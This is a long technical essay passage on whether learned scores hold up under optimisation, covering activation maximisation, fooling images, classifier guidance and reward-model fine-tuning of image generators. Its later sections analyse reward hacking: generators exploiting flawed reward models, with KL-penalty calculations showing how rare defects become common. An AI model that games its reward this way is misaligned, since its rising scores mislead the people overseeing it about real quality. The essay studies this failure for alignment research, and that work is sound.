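The result is roughly a sample from a distribution proportional to p(τ) × h(τ), where τ is a trajectory, p(τ) measures how realistic it is, and h(τ) measures how desirable it is. A common choice for h is e raised to the total reward. Scoring 10 points higher then multiplies a trajectory's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it is as likely to be sampled as a rival that is 22,000 times more realistic. If a trajectory's score is mistakenly high enough, it could still be chosen despite being unrealistic.

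In a maze test, Diffuser's program fixed the start and the goal, and its network filled in the route. Diffuser scored 119.5 on average, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. The best other learned method scored 47.0, and a conventional planner that had the true rules of the maze scored 16.2. The training data were trips between random locations, so Diffuser beat the expert without seeing expert examples of the task. In another demonstration, it learned only from straight paths and joined pieces of them into V-shaped ones. Both results suggest that sampling can produce things that aren't in the data, though a new route through a maze is only modestly novel.

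Diffuser, which uses a network to sample plans, averaged 77.5 on a set of simulated walking and running tasks, close to the best method's 78.9. When Janner and colleagues put the same network inside a conventional search, it did no better than random actions. The network had learned the same things in both cases, so the failure came from searching for the best plan instead of sampling a good one.

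These experiments provide less evidence about the reliability of learned scores. The maze tests did not use a learned score, because the goal was a fixed location. The walking tests did, but there Diffuser only matched methods that plan in other ways. Cannell also noted that giving the score more influence in such planners produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

Later systems have developed the idea in two directions. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review of the field, describes Diffusion-QL, which trains the generator with a learned estimate of future reward so that it samples high-value actions more often. *SkillDiffuser* (2023) trains its generator on labelled trajectories and then produces new ones to match a requested label, so planning becomes sampling from p(x | label). It has no separate reward model, and so no score that a search could exploit, but the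 planner still depends on the person or system that supplied the labels.

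## Activation maximisation: searching for what a network rates highest

The search Soares had in mind is a standard research tool called activation maximisation. Researchers use it to find out what a unit in a network responds to by constructing an image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle.

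Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give two reasons to construct images instead of picking them from a collection. The collection may not contain the images that would activate a unit most. And if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

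### The procedure

The basic method has five steps:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter that activation.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation reaches a target or the steps run out.

The search changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The unit can be in a middle layer, or it can be an output such as "bell pepper". If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, each round replaces x with x + ε × ∂a/∂x, where ε sets the size of the step. This is almost the same as making an adversarial example, except that the image can move any distance from where it started. The search stops at a local peak, an image that no small change would improve, so a higher-scoring image may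 exist.

Most researchers also subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for unrealistic images, and look for the image that maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts as a prior, meaning an assumption about which images are realistic. Suppose that a(x) is log p(face | x), that the penalty is −log p(x), and that λ is 1. The search then maximises log p(face | x) + log p(x), which by Bayes' rule is log p(x | face) plus a constant. With this penalty, the search looks for the densest image with the label "face". Without one, it looks for the image with the highest score. Neither has to look like a typical face, since the densest images from a diffusion model can be cartoons or blurs.

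### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) mainly used artificial evolution to find images that a network scored highly. Their program altered images at random and kept a new image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some category than it had given any earlier image. In one version, the program changed individual pixels, which produced something like television static. In another, it changed a formula that coloured each pixel according to its position, which produced regular patterns.

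They tested a network that read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1% and a version of AlexNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Kind of image | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digit reader | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.6% |
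| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

People would not have recognised most of these images as members of their categories. The static images usually failed to get high confidence from AlexNet, but the network assigned at least 99% confidence to the best image for 45 categories. Following the gradient, as in the five steps above, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

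The patterns shared features with the objects the network classified them as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated one element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly.

A toy classifier shows how repeating a feature could raise the score. Suppose a network adds 2 points to a score s for every pair of fox ears in a picture, and gives the probability of "fox" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One pair of ears gives 88%, two pairs give 98%, and five pairs give 99.995%. This rule could work well on ordinary photographs, because pictures with five pairs of fox ears are rare. But a search for the highest score will add as many ears as will fit.

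Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more general explanation. A classifier divides all possible images among its categories, so the region it assigns to "fox" can be far larger than the part that photographs of foxes occupy. They propose that a model of p(x), the probability of an image, might help by showing that a fooling image is improbable. Later work makes this less promising, since generators trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to images of house numbers than to those photographs.

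Different networks shared some of the errors. When the researchers trained a second copy of AlexNet from different starting weights, it gave the same label to about 64% of the patterns evolved for the first. But only about 6% got at least 99% confidence from both, so the extreme scores were mostly specific to one network. When the researchers averaged the scores of three different networks, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

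These networks are old, and the version of AlexNet used mislabelled about 43% of ordinary test photographs, so the experiments are poor evidence of how easily the same search would fool a current classifier. But they do show that a network can classify more than 99% of ordinary digits correctly and still give its highest scores to images that don't look like digits.

### Correcting the errors as a search finds them

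Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this in the digit reader by adding the fooling images to its training set under a new label, "fooling image", and retraining it. They did this 15 times. By the end, a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

The remedy worked better for AlexNet, where one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But part of the improvement came from rejecting a whole style of picture, including pictures that people can recognise. The researchers took 70 pictures, such as recognisable faces or objects, that people had evolved using similar formulas, and the retrained network put 45 of them in the new category.

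A GAN makes corrections of this kind throughout its training. Its second network, the discriminator, keeps training on the generator's latest images, labelled "generated", and so learns to give a lower score to whatever the generator has just exploited.

If engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator should drift away from a realistic variety of faces, because it would now be searching for whatever a fixed network rates highest.

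Part of the prediction follows from the generator's loss. Against a fixed discriminator, this loss is an average over the images the generator produces, so it is lowest when the generator produces only the image that the discriminator rates most real. The exception is a discriminator that gives many images the same top rating, as an ideal one would if the generator already matched the photographs perfectly.

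It is harder to predict whether the repeated image would still look like a face, because that depends on the discriminator's errors, how long training continues and which images the generator can make. But the argument does limit what we can conclude from good generated faces. They show that a generator and a discriminator can produce realistic faces when each is repeatedly updated in response to the other, but not whether the final discriminator would score a face highest.

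### From hand-made penalties to generators

Researchers who wanted to understand networks found unrecognisable images a nuisance and designed methods to prevent them. Some methods penalised very bright or dark pixels, or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shifted or rotated the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived such changes could build up. DeepDream, from 2015, produced its pictures by raising the activations of all the units in a layer at once.

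These methods produced clearer textures and more natural colours, but often failed to form coherent objects. An image for "bell pepper" might show scattered pieces of shiny green pepper but no complete one. Nguyen and colleagues note that this could be because the network learned only the parts, or because a search that changes pixels separately can add another part more easily than it can build a coherent whole.

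Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of the hand-made penalties with a generator. Their generator turned a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels:

maximise over y: a(G(y)) − λ|y|,

where G(y) is the image that the generator makes from the list y. Every candidate was therefore an image that the generator could draw. They also kept each number within a range based on its usual values for photographs.

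The results included candles, lipsticks and table lamps that looked almost real. These were whole objects, which suggested that the classifier had learned more than parts. Faces of people and animals came out less well. The researchers had chosen the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. So a recognisable image from this method is not necessarily the one with the highest activation, even among the images the generator could produce.

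Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, applied the method to faces. They took a network that had learned to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with 40 facial attributes. They then chose units near the end of the network and searched StyleGAN2's space of faces for those that activated each unit most. The search started from the average face, at a point ŵ in that space, and maximised

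a(G(w)) − λ|w − ŵ|².

Most of the results could pass for real people. With a smaller λ, they looked more like caricatures, with exaggerated features and unusual shapes.

As a simplification, suppose the activation rises by g for every unit of distance r from the average face. With a penalty of weight λ, the search maximises gr − λr², which peaks at r = g/(2λ). Halving the penalty doubles the distance from the average face, and with no penalty the search would never stop. The images look human because the penalty keeps the search near the middle of a space made up almost entirely of faces.

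These faces do not directly answer Soares's challenge, because the units responded to particular facial features and none measured how face-like an image was. The generator also excluded nearly all non-face images before the search began.

### How much of the realism comes from the prior

If a search can only produce realistic images, a realistic result is weak evidence about the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator had this limitation by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal categories and 1,000 altered ones. For one classifier, they cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged the pieces. For another, they swapped the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs. They then used the same generator to maximise the outputs for both sets of categories.

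For the normal categories, the images usually showed whole objects with natural colours and sharp detail. For the altered categories, they showed objects in pieces, in the wrong colours, or with washed-out detail. The generator was the same in every case, so the differences must have come from what the classifiers had learned.

The images also depended on the mix of training photographs. The images for "school bus" rarely showed a complete bus, and only 2% of the training photographs showed a standard view of one. When the researchers moved those photographs into a separate category and trained a new classifier, the image for that category showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. So a strange-looking image can sometimes accurately reflect the training data.

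Two facts weaken the evidence that the realism came from the classifiers. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of the study's main network, so it was not independent of that network. Image quality also tended to fall when the researchers used the same generator on networks with other designs.

Szabó and colleagues found more direct signs of the prior's influence. They compared each StyleGAN2 face with an image made for the same unit without a face generator. The two images often shared distinctive features, but some traits that recurred across runs, such as the person's gender, came from the search rather than the unit.

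In another test, they reversed a unit's largest weights one after another. Eventually the search could no longer move away from the average face it had started from, so the badly damaged unit still produced a picture of a face.

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that realism penalties in general impose an interpretation on the network before anyone looks at it. The paper also describes a case in which the maximised images revealed a choice in the training data. Gabriel Goh had used the generator method on a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography, and the images it rated least pornographic were pastoral scenes with hills and streams. Images of kitchens or car parks would fit "not pornography" equally well. Goh concluded that the training set had probably used pastoral landscapes as its negative examples.

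### Robust classifiers and recognisable extremes

A classifier can also be trained so that its high-scoring images look right with little help from a prior. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used networks trained on adversarial examples. They made each image as follows:

1. Fit a bell curve to the photographs in a category, such as a breed of dog.
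2. Draw a random starting image from it, which gives a blurry patch of plausible colours.
3. Change the pixels, over 60 steps, to raise the classifier's score for that category.
4. Keep the image within a distance of 40 from where it started.

The results were varied and recognisable, and the researchers showed random samples instead of picking the best. They used no generator and no penalty for noise or extreme pixels. The classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet categories was only 45% accurate on photographs, so high accuracy can't explain why its high-scoring images were recognisable.

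Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe this kind of training as a way to impose a prior on the features a network learns. The prior in the generator experiments restricts the search, whereas this one is part of the learned concept, so the realism of the images depends more on the concept itself.

The distance limit of 40 is about a third of the typical distance between two photographs, so most of these searches stayed fairly close to where they started. But Santurkar and colleagues also ran a demonstration with nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects, in which they set the limit at 300, more than twice the typical distance, and searched for 500 steps. The images still resembled the target category. This demonstration is probably the closest anyone in this line of work has come to meeting Soares's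 challenge, although a search of 500 steps from a photograph can stop far short of the highest-scoring image.

Two automatic measures of image quality ranked the images in opposite order. The inception score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently, was 259 for the robust classifier's images and 233 for those of BigGAN, then a leading generator. By the Fréchet distance, where lower is better, the robust classifier's images were much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, and so may get unduly confident labels, which would inflate their inception score.

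Robust training doesn't fix gaps in the training examples either. Researchers took a robust classifier trained to tell horses from zebras and tried to turn an image of a zebra into a horse by raising the image's "horse" score. This failed, apparently because the classifier had learned the background, like the network in Yudkowsky's tank story, and associated horses with blue sky.

More recent work suggests that ordinary classifiers may also contain more of what is needed to make realistic images than fooling images imply. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) argue that networks trained to discriminate between images have hidden generative capabilities, which a search can bring out by adjusting an image at several resolutions at once. Broad shapes and fine detail then change together, which makes it harder for the search to raise the network's score with fine static alone.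 Adjusting several resolutions together is a much weaker prior than a trained generator, since it contains no information about what any object looks like.

An unrecognisable maximum may therefore be partly due to the search method. When a classifier gives high scores to both a realistic fox and a patch of static, which one is found depends partly on how the search is done. This helps anyone who controls the search, but the classifier still gives the static a high score.

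### Images evolved for face cells in monkeys

For comparison, some cells in a monkey's visual cortex fire much more for faces than for other objects. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) searched for the images these cells respond to most. They counted a cell as a face cell if it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

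Nobody can calculate gradients through a living brain, so the researchers used an evolutionary search again. A generator made a set of images from noise, electrodes measured how strongly a cell fired in response to each one, and a program kept the images with the strongest responses and varied them to make the next set. The main analysis covered 39 images evolved for face cells in four macaques and 47 for other cells.

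On the whole, face cells fired as strongly for the evolved images as for photographs of faces, and some fired more strongly. One cell averaged 26 spikes per second for human faces and 18 for monkey faces, but 64 for the images evolved for it.

Most of the images did not look like faces to people. Viewers who were asked to describe the images evolved for face cells in one word said "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" only 4%. Other common answers were "dog" and "art". In further experiments, new groups of viewers said whether each image contained a face and rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

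| Images | Viewers who said it contained a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row controls for the generator's inability to draw photographic images. Bardon and colleagues had it reproduce real faces as closely as it could, and people still recognised them, so the generator's style explains only part of the low ratings.

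On natural images, the firing of face cells correlated moderately with how face-like people found the image, with an average correlation of 0.44. Face-selective cells followed the ratings to some extent even among pictures of objects. But the evolved images produced very high firing rates and received very low ratings. This resembles a learned score that tracks the right quality on familiar images but fails on the images it rates highest.

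The comparison has weaknesses. The cells belonged to monkeys and the viewers were human, and a monkey might find the evolved images more or less face-like than a person does. A single cell is also only a small part of how an animal recognises a face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that cells in two face-selective areas responded mainly to local features such as the eyes or mouth, and very little to combinations of them. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells also respond to the place where a face ought to be, such as the space above a body, even if something else is there.

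A monkey could therefore have an accurate concept of a face even though no single face cell represents it accurately. The same could be true of a network and the units in its middle layers, so strange images for those units are weak evidence against the concept that the whole network computes. Fooling images are stronger evidence because they make the network's final output wrong. The equivalent in a person would be sincerely reporting that an image of static is a starfish, and the macaque experiment found nothing like that.

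### Predicting a unit's responses from its maximum

If a maximised image captures what a unit detects, people who study it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with units throughout an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants studied images that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when they studied maximised images, compared with 50% for guessing. When they studied ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

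Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants scored 67% after studying maximised images, about the same after studying photographs, and 60% without studying any images. Maximised images should have had an advantage in this task, because they are supposed to isolate the feature the unit responds to.

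Both experiments used one type of network and one method of making the images. They also tested predictions only on photographs, so they measured how well a maximum predicts the network's behaviour on familiar cases. Familiar examples predict that behaviour at least as well.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give a reason to expect this. They maximised the output for each category in the same type of network, and compared the activations these images produced with those from photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a maximised "cat" were about as unlike those from photographs of cats as the activations from photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the network was reaching the same answer largely through different processing.

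Geirhos and colleagues also proved that we can infer very little about a function's other values from knowing where it is highest and lowest. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know which images give those two values. For a third image, the activation could be anything in between. A guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5, and no other rule for guessing can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a trained neural network. This result concerns the worst case, so Borowski's participants could still do much better than chance.

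High activation may not show what a network uses. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, that the images that activate a unit most are not always those in which the unit contributes most to the network's answer.

The same logic applies to the argument about values. A concept can have an alien-looking maximum and still be accurate on ordinary cases, but a single fooling image proves that a network gives some false high scores. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have stopped at a local peak or used a prior that excluded such images. A strong prior is therefore useful for learning what a unit usually detects, but a test of whether a score stays reliable under a powerful optimiser should allow every image the optimiser could produce.

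## Guided generation: steering a generator toward a learned score

Cannell's reply to Gao relied on generators that follow a learned score without maximising it. Image generators do this through guidance, which steers a picture toward a label or a high score during generation. Engineers can also retrain a generator so that its output scores higher even without guidance. Both methods have a setting for how much the score counts relative to realism. Researchers can use it to increase the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the process selects for a high score, and see how the pictures change.

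### Removing noise under guidance

A diffusion model learns from photographs that a program has partly covered with noise. At each training step, the program picks a photograph x and a noise level, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

noisy image = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1.

The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the noise ε. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and ε. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise and removes a little of it.

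The estimated noise also shows how to make the image more probable. If the training set is a single photograph x, its noisy versions follow a bell curve around a·x, and the gradient of the log density, ∇log p, is −(noisy image − a·x)/b², which equals −ε/b. The same relation holds for larger training sets if the network's estimate is as good as possible. Removing noise therefore moves the image along ∇log p, where p is the density of images at the current noise level.

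Guidance adds a second gradient, which points toward images that a classifier is more likely to give the requested label:

∇log p(x) + w × ∇log p(label | x).

At w = 1, this is the gradient of log p(x | label) by Bayes' rule, so the generator should produce ordinary examples of the label. At higher w, the target distribution is proportional to p(x) × p(label | x)ʷ. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, guidance weights the first 1.5 times as heavily as the second at w = 1 and about 58 times as heavily at w = 10.

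Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noisy photographs and used it to guide a generator that received no labels. At a guidance weight of w = 1, the classifier gave the requested category a probability of about 50% for the finished pictures, but the pictures did not look like they belonged to it. At w = 10, the probability was close to 100%, and a request for a corgi produced recognisable corgis. More optimisation pressure therefore improved the results here, although in theory w = 1 should have been enough.

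The next table gives the measurements. Recall is the share of real photographs that lie close to some generated picture, so it measures variety. Precision measures the realism of individual pictures.

| w | Precision | Recall | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.0 |

Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore asked whether guided pictures get good marks only because the automatic measures of quality also depend on classifiers. Their alternative needs no separate classifier. During training, the program hides the label from the network some of the time, for example in 10% of cases, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a label. By Bayes' rule,

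∇log p(label | x) = ∇log p(x | label) − ∇log p(x).

The program can therefore take the estimate made without the label and add w times the difference between the two estimates. This method produced the same trade-off between quality and variety as using a classifier, which suggests that the improvement in quality did not come only from exploiting flaws in the measures. Most text-to-image systems now use this method.

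### What stronger guidance does to pictures

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on pictures 128 pixels wide. They count guidance from zero, so the table adds 1 to their guidance values to match the formula above.

| w | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

The inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels pictures confidently, kept rising as guidance increased. The Fréchet distance, which also depends on variety, was best with slight guidance and got much worse with stronger guidance. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours.

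*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) explains the oversaturated colours by splitting each correction into two parts. One part is parallel to the network's current prediction of the finished picture, so adding it only multiplies that picture by a number. Suppose this part is 5% as long as the prediction and w is 15. Adding it then multiplies every value by 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7. On a scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.85, and a value of 0.8 becomes 1.36, which is off the scale. The other part is at right angles to the prediction and provides most of the improvement in quality.

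Sadat and colleagues shrink the parallel part, limit the size of each correction and partly cancel directions that earlier steps followed. For one generator at w = 4, this raised recall from 0.48 to 0.62 and left precision at 0.85. For Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, it cut average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 but barely changed recall.

In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) instead change when the guidance acts. Constant guidance has most of its effect in the noisiest steps, which determine layout and colour, so they concentrate the guidance at intermediate noise levels. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only eight steps per picture. The preference score in the table comes from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human judgements to score pictures.

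| w | Saturation: constant / scheduled | Preference score: constant / scheduled | Variety: constant / scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 / 0.21 | −0.50 / −0.52 | 6.5 / 6.8 |
| 11 | 0.32 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.03 | 5.2 / 5.3 |
| 23 | 0.47 / 0.33 | −0.33 / +0.03 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
| Real photographs | 0.33 | +0.38 | not given |

With constant guidance, the preference score rose and then fell as w increased. Measured variety recovered slightly at w = 23, but Jiang and Ma warn that distorted colours and broken shapes can raise this measure without adding meaningful variety. A separate score for how well pictures match their captions peaked at 31.4, above the 30.6 that real photographs get for their own captions. So a generated picture can score higher than a real photograph on such a learned measure while looking less natural.

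Jiang and Ma also proved that guidance does not generally sample from p(x) × p(label | x)ʷ, even with perfect networks. Their example used ten points on a circle, where the label made four neighbouring points twice as likely as the rest. Under the formula, those four should stay equally common at any w. At w = 9, the rarest of them appeared a tenth as often as the most common. Adjusting the timing raised that ratio to 0.81, so some of the lost variety comes from the sampling procedure and not from what the network has learned.

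Other recent methods also help, within limits. Autoguidance steers away from a weaker version of the same generator instead of an unlabelled one. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that its pictures become over-saturated above a guidance strength of about 2, and that removing the parallel part raises the limit to between 2.5 and 3. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), a method for choosing the starting noise made Stable Diffusion's pictures more varied at every strength tested, although variety still fell as guidance increased.

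### Training a generator on a learned score

Guidance doesn't change the generator's weights, but in 2023 researchers began to train image generators directly on learned scores of beauty or human preference. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which generates pictures, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the finished picture's score, then adjusts the weights to raise that score.

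When DDPO was used to train a generator of realistic animal pictures on a learned score of beauty, the generator began to produce artistic drawings. The drawings may well be more beautiful, so their high scores are not clearly wrong. In another experiment, pictures were rewarded for compressing into small files, and the generator dropped the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. A computer can measure file size exactly, so that score contained no error, but it left out almost everything people want from a picture.

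The DRaFT paper blamed such results on deficiencies in the scores. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that a generator would lose its variety even with a perfect score. If training maximises the average score and nothing else, the best generator produces only its highest-scoring picture. Both explanations can be right, because the generator would repeat one picture in either case, and that picture would be excellent if the score were perfect but might be bad if the score were faulty.

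Recent systems still have these problems. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) lists over-saturated colours, exaggerated features, unnatural layouts and a severe loss of variety. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on human-preference scores tends to make pictures converge on a few styles and colours, while training on automatic checks of a picture's contents often removes or simplifies backgrounds.

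In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on several scores. Janus-Pro builds pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise. Training on a human-preference score called HPS led to vivid, over-saturated pictures, while training on an object detector's score led to plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Every score they tried also led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

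They then showed that the scores often failed to penalise such faults. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one faulty. HPS gave the sound picture a higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. A widely used beauty score did so in only 84, and rated the faulty picture higher more often than not. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

But training on these imperfect scores still helped. On WISE, a separate benchmark, training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's ratings for realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and for matching the request from 0.24 to 0.30. Hong and colleagues then developed an additional score for detecting faults, using only about 200 example pictures. It ranked the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the faulty one higher in 39. Adding it to the training raised realism to 0.58, but because it is also a learned score,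 longer training might exploit its mistakes too.

A rising score alone can't reveal over-optimisation, because it rises whether or not the pictures improve. Researchers therefore also track scores that weren't used in training. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS raised HPS and beauty scores but lowered measures of whether the right objects were present. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports a milder case. When its generator trained on an automatic check of picture contents, a separate score for matching the text also rose, but a human-preference score fell slightly late in training. These comparisons work only if the scores fail in different ways. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, every score used in training missed the structural faults in the pictures.

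Another warning sign is a score that drops sharply when the picture changes slightly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.80 between the sharpness of one reward model and human preference. Its method replaces a picture's score with the lowest score of any picture within a small distance, so a picture scores well only if its close neighbours do too. Adversarial training similarly makes a classifier give the right label throughout a small neighbourhood.

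### How a penalty limits the search

The usual precaution is to penalise the new generator for departing from the original. Let p(x) be the probability that the original gives to a picture, q(x) the probability that the new one gives to it, and r(x) the learned score. Training then maximises the average, over the new generator's pictures, of

r(x) − β × log(q(x)/p(x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(q(x)/p(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

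This problem has an exact solution:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution q*. Since r(x) = β × log(q*(x)/p(x)) + β × log Z, the quantity being maximised equals β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. The first term does not depend on q, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero, which means q = q*.

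Suppose one in a million of the original generator's pictures is defective, and the learned score is wrongly 10 points higher for each defective picture than for a normal one. Training multiplies the odds of a defect by exp(10/β).

| β | Multiplier | Share of defective pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 268,000 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 17 million | 95% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

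Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes an occasional fault appear in nearly every picture. This happens because switching entirely to pictures with a base rate of one in a million incurs a penalty of β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. The penalty exceeds the 10 points gained when β = 1, but is only 6.9 when β = 0.5. The average score rises by almost 10 points, which would look like excellent progress to anyone watching only the score.

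Erdil guessed that the face-generating website that Grace used produces very unrealistic faces at about this rate. Training the same generator on a score that is higher for those faces could make them common.

Less powerful ways of using the score are safer. The DRaFT paper compares its method with generating 16 pictures and keeping the one with the highest score. If one in a million of the generator's pictures is defective, at most 16 in a million of the chosen pictures will be, even if a defective picture always scores highest. For 2% of the chosen pictures to be defective, the generator would have to produce about 20,000 candidates for each one kept.

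Guidance toward a label fits the same formula, with r(x) = log p(label | x) and β = 1/w, apart from the sampling errors that Jiang and Ma identified. But a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much guidance can amplify a defect at a given w. Reward models often have no such limit. If the classifier gives genuine pictures a probability of 0.9 and a defect a probability of 1, a defect with a base rate of one in a million needs w of about 131 to become as common as genuine pictures. If it gives genuine pictures 0.5 instead, w = 20 is enough.

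### A generator that has never seen a face

Gao compared this kind of guidance to training a language model on a score for essay quality, with a penalty for departing from ordinary text. The formula supports his claim that such a penalty trades quality for typicality, because it uses only a picture's score and base rate. At β = 1, a picture that scores 10 points higher than another but is a million times rarer remains rare, whether it is flawed or excellent.

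Gao made a prediction that could test this. He expected that if engineers trained a diffusion model on all kinds of images except ones with faces, then used a classifier to guide it toward faces, getting good ones would be "really fiddly or impossible". He expected most results to be strange and nightmarish.

To see how either outcome could arise, suppose the generator can produce animal faces, realistic human faces and meaningless patterns that wrongly get a high score. The last three columns give each kind's share of their combined total.

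| Picture | Base rate | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal face | 1 in 100 | 4 | 99.96% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| Human face | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.04% | 92.5% | 0.002% |
| Pattern | 1 in a trillion | 12 | Almost 0 | 7.3% | 99.998% |

A strong penalty gives animal faces and a weak one gives patterns, but human faces dominate at settings in between. Finding such a setting would take careful tuning. If human faces were as rare as the patterns, no such setting would exist, because the patterns would outnumber them at every β. The outcome therefore depends on whether a generator trained without human faces still makes them much more probable than high-scoring patterns.

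Indirect evidence is mixed. Bau and colleagues' church generator could not reproduce large human figures, although its training photographs included some people. But Nguyen and colleagues' generator, which had learned from normal photographs, could draw objects with swapped colours or rearranged pieces, and Janner and colleagues' planner joined straight paths into V-shaped ones. In both successes, only the arrangement of familiar parts was new, so they don't show that a generator could draw an unfamiliar kind of object. A direct test would require retraining a generator on a large image collection with every face removed, including those in paintings and statues.

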